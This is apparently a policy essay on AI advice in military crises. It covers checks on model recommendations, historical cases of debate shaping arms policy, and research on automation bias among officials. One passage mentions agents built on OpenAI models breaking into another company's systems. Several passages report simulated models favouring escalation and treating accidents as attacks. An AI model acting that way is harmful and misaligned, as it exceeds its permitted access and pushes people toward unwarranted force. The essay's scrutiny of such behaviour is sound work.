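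The benchmark offers limited but more direct evidence. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of questions with a "None of the above" option and let the models propose something else. On arms control, the models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which was not among the original options. None of the four studies tested translation or false-alarm detection.

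### Checks a crisis staff can run

| Check | What the staff does | Evidence from the four studies |
|---|---|---|
| Demand non-military options | Ask for several responses without force, with the case for each | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| Reword the question | Use neutral wording, remove the deadline, swap the two states | Tested: answers often change |
| Repeat the question and compare systems | Run each version several times on at least two models | Tested: answers differ between runs and between models |
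| Ask what would show an accident | Get a list of evidence before any recommendation | Not tested |
| Keep a person arguing against the recommendation | Give one officer that task and time to speak | Not tested |

"Tested" here means that an experiment measured the weakness the check is meant to reveal. None of the four studies measured whether a staff that ran the check made better decisions.

**Demanding non-military options** helps only if the request is specific. When the benchmark's models were allowed to reject the listed options, they proposed 40 alternatives, but at least one of the two expert reviewers judged 28 of them close to the models' usual answers. Of the other 12, eight moved toward restraint or cooperation and four toward more force. Staff should therefore name the measures they want the system to consider, such as a joint inquiry, a mutual pause or mediation, and ask what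 would have to be true for each to work.

Rewording the prompt is the easiest check. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The identity of the state made a larger difference. Across the models, the share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. South's staff could therefore describe the clash again with the two navies swapped. If the system recommends a strike for South but patience for North, somebody should ask why and tell the minister the answer. There may be a good reason, since states have different forces and doctrines.

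**Repeating the question** can reveal advice that does not appear in a single answer. If a system recommends a strike in one answer out of five on average, a single query has an 80% chance of missing this. Five independent queries have about a 67% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten have about an 89% chance. The purpose is to see the range of answers, not to treat the most common one as right, because a model can be consistently wrong.

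A second AI system can serve as a partly independent check on the first. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. But agreement between systems is weak evidence that their advice is sound. All three of Payne's models left the conciliatory options unused, so a staff comparing their advice would have seen no disagreement on this point.

**Asking what evidence would show an accident** is only a sensible precaution, but the tournament gives a good reason for it: Payne's models treated accidents as deliberate. A system that has already recommended retaliation may also interpret new facts as support for it. South's staff should first ask which observations would be more likely after a malfunction than after an attack. These might include an earlier error of the same kind, a gun taken off automatic or a destroyer moving away. Officers can then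 look for those signs themselves, without relying on the system to judge them.

The officer who argues against the recommendation should be human, at least for now. In *Human vs. Machine*, the simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Newer models may argue better than those older ones, but a model that writes both the recommendation and the objection could leave the same option out of both. The officer should see the original reports as well as the system's summary, and should speak before the minister states a preference.

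South's staff could write the neutral question, the swapped version and the list of non-military measures in peacetime, because they would not have an hour to do it in a crisis. They could also try them on the exact system they would use, with its usual instructions and documents. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the configured system because it may behave differently from the base model. In the crisis, two systems could answer three versions of the question five times each within minutes. The staff should decide beforehand who will read the 30 answers and which differences to report to the minister.

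## Whether public and expert debate changes policy

Most of what would help South's ministers, from a tested crisis line to a list of questions for an AI system, has to exist before the first shot. To prepare it, a government must spend money or give up some secrecy or freedom of action when nothing has gone wrong. Campaigners, researchers and journalists try to persuade governments to do this early. When a government then acts, they often claim credit, and outsiders struggle to check the claim because officials seldom record where they got an idea.

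### Three routes and a test for them

Debate could influence policy in at least three ways. Experts can supply a proposal that officials pick up when they suddenly need one. Public concern can make it risky for politicians to do nothing. Talks between rivals can establish shared definitions of terms such as "autonomous", which saves official negotiators time. The table lists what would count as evidence for each.

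| Route | Timing | Access | Documented link | Weak rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready proposals | The proposal existed before officials began work | Officials read the draft or attended the briefing | A memo, memoir or official text takes up specific features of it | Officials had no similar plan of their own |
| Public concern | Concern rose before the decision | Campaigners or voters reached the people who decide | Ministers or legislators cite the concern in records from the time | No attack, accident or intelligence report came at the same moment |
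| Shared terms | The talks defined a term before governments used it | Participants briefed their governments | Official texts use the same definition, not only the same word | Neither government already used the term |

Timing alone doesn't show that debate changed a policy. In November 2012 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and two days later the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons. Pentagon officials had been working on the directive for more than a year, so the report could not have prompted it.

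The routes can also combine. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a proposal may wait for years until a crisis or a new government opens a "window" for it. Sisson seems to mean something similar when she hopes her model will help people lay the groundwork for a path forward "when the time is right".

### The Washington-Moscow line

In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American Sunday magazine Parade, published an open letter asking President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev for a direct line between them to prevent an accidental war. Journalists later wrote that he pressed the idea on Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev in person. If those accounts are right, the campaign came at the right time and reached leaders who could act on it.

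But Gorkin was probably not the first to argue for a link. Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department until 1961, also argued for one and met resistance from colleagues and the military. On 18 April 1962, six months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States presented an outline disarmament treaty in Geneva that included rapid communication between heads of government. The communication proposal was a small part of a plan for the two countries to dismantle most of their armed forces, and the plan was never adopted.

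After the crisis, American diplomats separated the idea from general disarmament. Their paper of 12 December 1962 dealt with war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". According to Miller, they warned that a government could see hostile intent where there was none and respond far too strongly. The Soviet Union accepted the communications link but not the paper's more intrusive measures, such as observation posts. Miller calls the result the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, after years of fruitless talks.

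The documents therefore support the view that the crisis was the main reason for the agreement, though not the source of the idea. Parade's campaign may have made the line familiar enough that neither leader had to explain it at length, but the only evidence linking the magazine to the decision is that the campaign came first. Although the case had nothing to do with AI or automated weapons, it is still the best example of an existing proposal that was adopted after a crisis, and officials had written the version that succeeded.

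### WarGames and the directive of 1984

The film *WarGames*, released on 3 June 1983, is about a teenager who breaks into a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war, because the computer can launch missiles and does not distinguish a game from a real attack. President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of American cyber policy by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan retold the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the most senior American officer, whether it could happen. Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

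The evidence here is better than for Parade. A president asked a specific question about the film, and his biographer Lou Cannon separately records him discussing it with members of Congress. The evidence is weaker for the film's influence during the 15 months between his question and his signing of the directive. The directive replaced one that President Carter had issued in 1977, and it named foreign governments, terrorists and criminals as the threats. The Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981, and specialists had been warning about break-ins since the 1960s, so they already had the content for the new rules. The film probably brought the subject to the president's attention sooner than their reports would have, but it is much harder to show that it shaped the rules he signed.

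The evidence that WarGames influenced Congress is clearer. In 1984 a House committee's report on the first federal computer crime bill cited the film as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. But real break-ins may also have influenced Congress. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into several systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

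The directive and the law both dealt with intruders, but not with the film's more frightening premise, a machine with the authority to launch. Public alarm can move a subject up the agenda while leaving officials free to choose which part to act on.

### The campaign on autonomous weapons

Few governments had shown much interest in holding talks on autonomous weapons before a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. That November, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss these weapons. They held their first meeting on the subject in May 2014 and set up a formal group of experts in 2016. Campaigners attended the talks and spoke at them. The campaign therefore very likely helped put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda.

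It also supplied some of the vocabulary. Article 36, a small British organisation in the coalition, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and governments and researchers took it up. The phrase was still in use in 2026, when Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asked for a shared American and Chinese definition of it. This is about as clear a documented link between debate and policy as can be expected from shared terms. It also shows the limit of shared terms, since diplomats had by then used the phrase for over a decade without agreeing on what it required.

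The campaign has not obtained a treaty. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 study of public attitudes, attributes this to growing polarisation between states that want to explore the technology and states that worry about its humanitarian effects. By then the campaigners were looking for another forum, where willing states could agree on a ban without the rest. Earlier campaigns had done this with landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and a treaty without them would help very little in an incident between two large navies.

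Meanwhile, military programmes went ahead. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Shortly afterwards, current and former officials attended the CNAS workshop on rules for uncrewed systems. According to Founders Pledge, one participant believed that people spent more hours on confidence-building measures for such systems that day than on all previous days combined. This access to officials is valuable, and the draft was specific enough for them to use. But Founders Pledge had helped to fund the project, and its account of who attended does not cover what they did afterwards.

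### Human control of nuclear weapons

The proposal that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions is better documented. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 included a pledge to keep humans in control. In April 2023 several members of Congress introduced a bill to forbid spending federal money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system, which they presented as a follow-up to the commission's advice.

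That bill did not become law in its original form. In December 2024 Congress instead put a statement of policy into its annual defence act. Under this policy, AI should not compromise the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The timing, the access and the documented link are all good evidence of influence. The main weakness is that the commission had asked the government to affirm what it described as existing policy. The experts got a practice written down, which makes it harder for a later administration to drop quietly, but this does not show that they could have made the military give up something it wanted.

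The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 has the same American background. In May of that year, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to match the American pledge. The idea fairly clearly reached the summit from Washington, but that does not explain why Xi accepted it. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had been going on for five years by then and may have helped, but the public dates show only that the talks began before the statement.

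People who move between government and expert dialogues also carry ideas in both directions. Colin Kahl, who takes part in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, was the Pentagon's head of policy when the 2022 review came out. If a proposal from that dialogue resembles American policy, a former official may have brought the policy with him.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue as a case of influence

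Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published their proposals in September 2026, and Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents on September 25. The two may be connected. The Straits Times describes the dialogue's work as helping to inform official discussions.

Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May to open a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from the Chinese centre that co-hosts the talks. The September papers therefore cannot have caused that decision. They might have influenced the incident channel, but InfoCom reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating it in his preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. He also had a more urgent reason to do so than two papers, because agents built on OpenAI's models had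 broken into another company's systems in July. Jiang had also proposed a military hotline, whereas the governments announced a channel that finance and trade officials had negotiated.

Other groups also made suggestions. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities. In May, RealClearWire's opinion article *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) called for a cabinet-level meeting before the end of the year on limits for military AI. Some of the proposals had different aims. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the former official Chris McGuire wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American AI capabilities, while the analyst Paul Triolo wanted agreed red lines on cyber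 operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. The article calls both too ambitious for the next round of talks. With so many proposals, almost any official decision would have resembled one of them.

The case that debate influences policy is stronger over a longer period. Between 2019 and June 2026 the dialogue met 14 times, and each side published three studies of AI terminology, according to the Chinese edition of the Tsinghua report. Its American members include R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, who know what a government can use and discuss their own time in government in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman points out that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, and says unofficial talks let governments explore an idea with "total deniability".

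Deniability helps the talks but makes their influence hard to prove. An official who took an idea from the dialogue would have little reason to record its source, and neither government wants to look as if scholars from the other side had drafted its policy. A lack of public credit is therefore weak evidence about whether the talks influenced policy, and so is the timing of a paper.

Outsiders can at least check whether debate shaped policy through shared terms, because official texts influenced by the terminology studies should contain definitions from them. The September texts left "incident" undefined, and their most visible new term, "super intelligence", came from a president. The studies may still help the negotiators who have to write the definitions, and that would be a better time to look for their influence.

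Hass also gives a reason to value preparation over publicity. He calls the official AI talks of the Biden years "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they could achieve. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that those talks took place in May 2024 and that no further official talks followed for more than two years. Experts had been meeting throughout, but their work was evidently not enough to make an official meeting succeed when the officials had not prepared.

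### How far opinion moves with the question

Public concern can constrain a government only if it persists after the government has responded to it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite polls, partly because the Martens Clause, restated in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers argue that a weapon most people find abhorrent would violate the clause. In one poll that *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites, about 61% of respondents across several countries opposed autonomous weapons.

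The study itself tested how firm that opposition is. In June 2022, 999 American adults read about a United Nations force preparing to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone whose pilot selects the target and one whose computer does. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

With no information about risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that the two drones were equally error-prone roughly doubled the odds of choosing it. Telling them that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians raised those doubled odds about tenfold. From a starting share of 7%, these ratios imply that about 13% and then 61% would choose the autonomous drone. A larger advantage in accuracy made no significant further difference, so a substantial minority preferred a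 human pilot even then.

In a separate survey, 300 people guessed the risk themselves, on average putting it at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Much of the opposition seems to depend on this expectation of error. By contrast, telling people that named officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone.

Respondents in the experiment had to pick one of two drones and could not reject the strike, so someone who chose the autonomous drone may have considered it the lesser evil. Even so, campaigners who argue mainly from accidents face a risk, because a defence ministry could respond with test results that show fewer errors than human crews make, and the public would have no way to check them.

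The finding does not seem to be limited to Americans. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of using autonomous weapons overall.

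*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey that asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. This autonomous weapon had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, though the paper once gives it as 3.5.) People who rejected machine decisions over life and death on principle were less willing to accept the autonomous weapon, but no less willing to accept military AI in general.

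Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as dangerous to oppose its military use, but their survey found that such people tended to support it slightly more. This is the result that fits least well with the idea that public concern leads to restraint. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who think AI is powerful and expect rivals to use it conclude that their own country must have it too. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot show that warnings cause support, and the same people may simply regard AI as important in every respect. Still, the result gives campaigners a reason to doubt that frightening the public will produce the policy they want.

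### Rivalry, and the replies to it

The same reasoning applies to governments. In the paper built around Sisson's model, Xiao Qian, a Chinese member of the dialogue, explains it with the security dilemma, a concept the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. States have no authority above them to protect them, and each is unsure what the others intend, so each arms for its own safety. The others see the weapons but not the motive and arm in turn, until all of them are less safe than when they began.

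Xiao thinks that American and Chinese competition in AI fits this pattern. No binding global treaty restrains it. Washington limits technology exports to protect its security, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. If she is right, better arguments may not help much, because an official can fully understand the danger and still conclude that stopping alone would be worse.

Recent statements support this view. Weeks before he agreed to the incident channel, Trump urged American companies not to slow down, so as to stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. That September, China's state security minister wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, The Straits Times reports. VOA quotes McGuire as saying that the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship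 can bear. According to the researcher Lora Saalman, both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems even when they made their 2024 nuclear pledge.

Xiao still wants both governments to keep official channels open in a crisis. She also wants them to stop describing the competition as a struggle for survival, and to define the areas where they will not cooperate and then stop enlarging them. Edelman and Hass answer the objection more directly, saying that mutual interest, not trust, has sustained their dialogue. Two governments that distrust each other can still both want to avoid an accidental war.

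The cases in this section suggest that this reply works when a measure takes little away from the militaries involved. The 1963 hotline and the 2024 nuclear pledge took almost nothing away from either side. A ban on autonomous weapons would take away something that several militaries want, and 13 years of campaigning have not produced one. Rivalry therefore seems to limit what debate can achieve without making it useless. This is moderately good news for incidents at sea, because militaries would give up little by adopting a message form for duty officers or giving notice of exercises, although they would give up more by pledging to keep guns off automatic.

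Debate can also make rivalry worse. In the late 1950s American politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's government had other reasons for the build-up, so the same caution applies as with Parade. But the case shows that public alarm can push governments toward arming as well as toward restraint.

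Some scholars fear this could happen again. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, since it encourages each side to cut corners on safety and discourages cooperation. Edelman calls the arms race "an unhelpful frame". Competition in military AI is real, and experts who avoided the word "race" could fairly be accused of misleading the public. But they can describe the competition accurately without suggesting that whoever finishes first will be safe. In the strait, a faster gun would not have helped North, because its gun fired at the wrong thing.

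## Whether awareness changes what leaders do in a crisis

When Reagan asked whether the events of *WarGames* could happen, his general took a week to answer, and Reagan signed a directive 15 months later. A leader in a crisis has much less time. South's minister may have read every report on faulty warning systems and still approve the strike the software recommends, because the frigate's captain is waiting and nobody has prepared another plan. Believing that automated systems fail is easier than doubting a particular one in front of colleagues, when people may die if that system is right.

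People also act against their own judgment even when they face no deadline. In the early 1980s, KGB headquarters told its officers in Western capitals to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because headquarters had asked for them.

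### Too much trust and too little

An operator with automation bias may follow a machine's bad advice, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two Patriot accidents in 2003, in which three people died partly because the army relied by default on the system's automatic settings.

The opposite mistake is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives Flight 655 as an example, but that crew seems to have misread Aegis's correct data rather than rejected it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a clearer example. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the stick because the flight computer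 sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than he can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

Warning officers about automation bias can increase their undue distrust of a system. In an example with invented figures, a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Before the warning, officers accept 60% of the wrong recommendations and reject 5% of the right ones, so they make 12 + 4 = 16 mistakes. After the warning, they accept 35% of the wrong recommendations and reject 30% of the right ones, so they make 7 + 24 = 31 mistakes. They follow bad advice much less often but make almost twice as many mistakes overall.

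The warning might still be justified. It prevents five wrong acceptances but causes 20 wrong rejections, so it does more good than harm if a wrong acceptance is more than four times as harmful as a wrong rejection. This is plausible when the software recommends a strike, but much less so when it reports an incoming missile. It would be better to teach officers to tell good advice from bad, which a general warning does not do.

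### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each time seeing a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds before answering. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

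The researchers also measured each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Among people who received advice from the algorithm, the chance of changing their answer was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI overrate their understanding of it and rely on it too much, while those who know more are better at judging when to trust it.

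The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It shows how often people changed their answers, but not how often they were wrong to do so. The average participant got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there were very few people at the expert end. The study also did not assign participants their backgrounds, so the results cannot show that a course would move a person along the curve.

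Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can fairly stand in for the people who identify aircraft, because fairly junior personnel do that job and it needs no special expertise. That may be true of a radar operator, but a minister has hours instead of seconds, hears from advisers who disagree, and is responsible for any deaths. Participants in an online survey know that nothing will happen if they are wrong.

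A later study suggests that even junior officers differ from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, they found that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following the AI when it was wrong about one of the easier pictures, versus 18.2% for the public. The published raw shares, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they apparently also count rounds in which the AI was right.

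Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The army selects its cadets, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also scored higher in the practice rounds, with 77% compared with 52% for the public. Background in AI made no significant difference in the adjusted comparison, which counts against AI lessons as the explanation.

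The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of cases. This figure seems unreliable. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but it counts 516 rounds, nearly as many as the total expected with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of those rounds with advice). The count therefore appears to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it when the AI agreed.

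### Whether training helps, and for how long

Experience in a job reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

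AI training does not remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

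Other research is more encouraging about officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies showing automation bias had used paid online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated and corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. Putting the original radar track one click away might therefore help a crisis staff more than further lectures about bias.

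Researchers disagree about the effect of time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn treat it as well established, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests the effect may depend on the task.

Very few studies have tested how long the effects of training last. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that tested people at least 14 days after training against any cognitive bias, and found 12. Several retested people after eight or twelve weeks. Games in which players made biased judgments and received feedback usually still had an effect by then, and worked better than videos. But most of these studies covered the same few biases, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms a belief, and none covered automation bias.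 Only one tested whether the training affected behaviour in a different setting. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

An official who takes a course in his first month may face a crisis three years later. Current evidence doesn't show whether the course would still have any effect.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

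Petrov is the usual example of someone whose awareness stopped a disaster. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellite system, when the system reported an American missile launch and then four more. He told his headquarters that the alarm was false. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

A retired Soviet general confirmed the false alarm in the 1990s. We know Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm mainly from interviews he gave years later, including one with David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. He was an engineer who had worked on the warning system and helped write its instructions, and he knew the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have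 detected missiles so soon after launch. He said he was never certain and had relied partly on a gut feeling.

If his account is right, detailed knowledge of one system's weaknesses and of how an enemy would probably attack helped him. A general warning that computers make mistakes would have helped him much less. The West Point cadets also responded to specific information. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser was thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they heard that it was still in testing.

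The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is an inference. For war to follow, his superiors would have had to believe the alarm, pass it on and persuade the Soviet leadership to launch before the radar could confirm anything. The case is also only one man's decision on one night, and if the missiles had been real, that decision would now be a standard example of undue distrust.

### Proud Prophet

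Three months earlier, in June 1983, the Pentagon had run a secret wargame called Proud Prophet. More than 200 people took part over about two weeks, using real American war plans. AI and automated weapons were not central to the game. In the best-known account, from *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strategist Paul Bracken writes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey made the main American decisions without most players knowing. When the American side in the game used a few nuclear weapons to show resolve, the Soviet side responded with a much larger attack, and about half a billion people died in the first exchanges.

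Bracken writes that ideas such as limited nuclear strikes disappeared from American rhetoric and planning after the game. The Pentagon blacked out much of the official report on the game before releasing it, so outsiders cannot check how far plans changed or why. American rhetoric did soften over the next year. But millions of people had been campaigning for a nuclear freeze, an election was approaching, and some of Reagan's advisers already wanted talks with Moscow.

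The game provides no evidence of how its players would have behaved in a real crisis, even if it changed the plans. Neither Weinberger nor Vessey had to advise on using nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet Union, and nobody recorded before the game what they would have recommended.

### The Day After and Able Archer

Reagan's reaction to *The Day After* is much better documented. The television film shows a nuclear war destroying the area around Lawrence, Kansas, and about 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen it at Camp David on 10 October. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", and concluded in the same entry that the United States had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. He took the film partly as support for a policy he already had.

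In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on higher alert, and Gordievsky later told the British that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for an attack. People ran the exercise without AI. The KGB did have an early decision-support system, a computer model that reduced the balance of power to a score, but the released documents do not show how much weight Soviet leaders gave it.

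Historians still disagree about how frightened those leaders were. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without meaning to. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that the Soviet leadership did not expect an attack.

On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. On 16 January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech. Most of the documented intelligence reports about Soviet alarm reached Washington later in 1984, which weakens the case that Able Archer prompted the diary entry or the speech. Reagan had also just received a briefing on the plans for nuclear war, which he called sobering. The film, the briefing and the general tension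 all came within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects.

The diary and the speech show a change in Reagan's thinking and language, but not what he would have done with a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, because he never faced one.

The clearest act of restraint during Able Archer came from Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, who knew less than Reagan later did. Perroots saw signs that Soviet units were raising their alert level and advised his commander not to respond in kind. The advisory board found that he had acted on instinct, without any guidance about Soviet fears. His advice was probably right, but it is hard to attribute it to awareness. A more nervous officer with a fuller picture of the Soviet alert might have recommended raising the American one.

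### What officials learn now

Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, presents the 2025 recommendations of an Australian National University project funded by the country's defence department. Its researchers discussed their drafts with senior Australian officials in July 2024. Several proposals concern awareness:

- Political and military leaders should learn that AI advice consists of guesses based on data, produced without understanding or judgment.
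- The Australian War College should make sure that officers understand data and decision-support algorithms.
- Intelligence staffs should have a "challenge function", people whose job is to question AI-enabled analysis, and should practise this before a crisis.
- Governments should not shorten the time for checking AI outputs, because that would build automation bias into their procedures.
- Researchers should use virtual reality exercises to find how fast a decision can go before people lose meaningful control.

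The reasoning behind the lessons for leaders is plausible. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that people already tend to defer to computers, and will defer more if fluent language leads them to think a system reasons like a person. A leader who knows how such a system produces its text may be less impressed by it. But the Australian recommendations include no measurement of whether anyone who followed them made better decisions. The virtual reality exercises would come closest to measuring this, because researchers could compare the same people's decisions at different speeds.

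The protection against embedded bias may be the most practical proposal because it does not depend on anyone remembering the course. If the rules require an officer to check the original track before a recommendation goes forward, he will probably do so.

Courses for officials already exist. West Point introduces every cadet to working with AI, and Stanford University runs a short AI programme for congressional staff. The AI Training Act of 2022 requires training for federal employees involved in buying and managing AI. It calls for the government to track participation and collect feedback, which can help improve a course but does not measure what participants do later.

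Exercises built around AI have the same gap. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to develop advanced AI, had run 43 times by 2024, and its organisers published patterns that facilitators had noticed. The South China Sea workshop of 2023 produced useful criticism of draft rules. The *Human vs. Machine* exercise did not vary whether teams were briefed on automated incidents. None of these programmes appears to have published a comparison of participants' later crisis decisions with those of similar people who did not take part.

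### A fair test

Researchers could run such a comparison by recruiting officials of similar rank and randomly assigning each to a briefing on automated incidents or to no briefing. Some weeks later, every official would play the same incident alone, such as the clash in the strait. Each would play South's minister, with a recommendation from the software to strike the destroyer, a captain asking for orders and ten minutes to decide.

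Before anyone plays, the researchers should define success as the official ordering South's forces to hold fire and contacting North before authorising any attack. People who do not know which officials were briefed should then score the decisions.

Suppose that 50% of officials hold fire and call first without the briefing, and 65% do so after it. Researchers normally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when the briefing has no effect. They also want good power, meaning a high chance of detecting a real effect, and usually aim for 80%. The number of officials needed in each group is roughly:

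n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the results would vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 170 officials per group, or 340 in all.

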